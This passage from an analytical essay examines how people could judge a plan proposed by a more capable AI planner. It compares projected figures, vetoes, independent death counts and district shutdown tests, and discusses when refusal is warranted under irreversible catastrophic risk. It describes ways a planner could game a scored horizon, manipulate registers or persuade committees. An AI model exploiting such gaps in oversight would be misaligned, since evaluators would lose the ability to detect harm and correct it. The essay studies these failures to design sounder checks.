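The counts would also have to come much faster than they do now. If they lagged by eight years, as they do on average in low-income countries, the first results would arrive after the countries had closed their old clinics. The plan would need its own yearly surveys, paid for in advance.

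### Figures as goal, veto and checkpoint

How useful figures are for judging the plan depends on how the evaluator uses them. The evaluator can treat them as a *goal* and choose the plan with the fewest projected child deaths. They can also serve as a *veto* on any plan projected to raise child deaths above the present trend, or as *checkpoints*, where the plan continues only while deaths counted by independent surveyors keep falling.

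| Use of the figures | Plan works | Plan fails in year two | Plan fails in year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | approved | approved | approved |
| Veto | approved | approved | approved |
| Checkpoints | continues | stopped early | stopped too late |
| Checkpoints, and the old clinics stay open | continues at higher cost | stopped early | stopped, with clinics to return to |

Using the figures as a goal rewards the planner for exploiting anything they omit. If the score covers only ten years, a plan improves its score by saving one more child in the ninth year, even if doing so risks a collapse in the eleventh.

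A veto puts less pressure on the figures because a higher score doesn't help a plan that has already passed. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the top-scoring plan of 10,000 was overrated by about 2.7 units, while a plan picked at random from those with above-average scores is overrated by about 0.6. But the random plan's true value is also only about 0.6 units, compared with 2.7 for the top-scoring plan, so the evaluator still needs a good way to choose among the plans that pass. A veto also can't stop a harmful plan whose projections are wrong, which is why all three versions get through.

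Checkpoints replace projections with counts, and this is enough to stop the early failure. By the end of the second year, surveyors would find that child deaths had risen, however persuasive the planner's explanation. The surveyors must not depend on the planner for pay, access or records. If the planner's clinics registered the deaths, for example, a gap in the register could look like a fall in deaths. The surveyors should also wait until the year has ended to choose which villages to visit, so that the planner can't favour those villages.

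The late failure passes every checkpoint that matters. Suppose the evaluator begins by thinking the working plan and the late failure equally likely, and each has a 95% chance of good counts through the sixth year. Good counts then leave the odds at

0.95 / 0.95 = 1

or exactly where they started. The evaluator would feel more confident after six good years, and would have reason to be more confident that the treatment works, but would have learned nothing about the danger that remains.

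The evaluator could veto any step that leaves a country unable to manage without the new system, which might help where more counts of child deaths would not. To check, the evaluator could switch the system off in a few districts for a month each year. If the old clinics and grain stores could still meet people's needs, the country could still go back to them. Surveyors can count how many districts pass this test without knowing how the AI systems set their prices.

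This would make the late failure survivable if a month's test showed what a permanent shutdown would be like. It might not, because districts could borrow staff and grain from their neighbours for a month, but not if the whole country had to manage alone. Keeping two systems would also cost money every year, and after six years of falling deaths many people would call that money wasted. Nor would the test protect against harms that nobody listed, such as a slow loss of people's influence over how their country is run.

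### The case for figures and the case for refusal

The best argument for figures is that the other promising methods depend on them. Hanson's traders need an official count to settle their bets. Debate helps most when a critic makes a claim that the judge can check, and many such claims are about quantities. People taking reversible steps need a count to know when to turn back. People can also understand a count of deaths without understanding the plan, and independent surveyors can repeat it. A planner might persuade a committee that a treatment works, but it can't change how many children have died by arguing. No other method on the list gives people less capable than the planner such a direct way to prove it wrong.

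This argument supports counts made while the plan is running much more than it supports projections.

The best argument for refusal concerns harms that people can't reverse. Suppose the plan would save ten million children if it worked but had some chance *q* of killing all 8.3 billion people. Even if only deaths in the present population mattered, approval would save lives on average only when

(1 − *q*) × 10 million > *q* × 8.3 billion

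which requires *q* to be below about one in 830. No judge described here could establish that. If people wanted to learn the risk from experience, they would need about 2,500 similar plans without a disaster before they could rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. They can't collect such a record, because the first disaster would end it. For a plan with that kind of danger, a small chance of error outweighs any improvement that the figures could show.

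The argument is weaker when the worst outcome is limited. If the late failure would kill 20 million people, approval would save lives on average as long as the chance of failure was below one in three. Trials and independent forecasts could plausibly support an estimate that low. Refusal is also dangerous, since a country that rejects the plan still faces wars and epidemics that the plan might have prevented. But someone has to estimate how bad the worst outcome could be, and for a plan nobody understands, that estimate may be as uncertain as the plan's benefits.

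The forty countries don't have to refuse the whole plan, however. They could accept the first six years but keep their clinics open until people understood the new system well enough to repair it. If the plan worked, they would still save many of the ten million children, but they would have to run two systems for longer. They could do this only if the plan's early steps were reversible. If a plan's first step might release something nobody could recover, they would have to decide before there were any results to measure.
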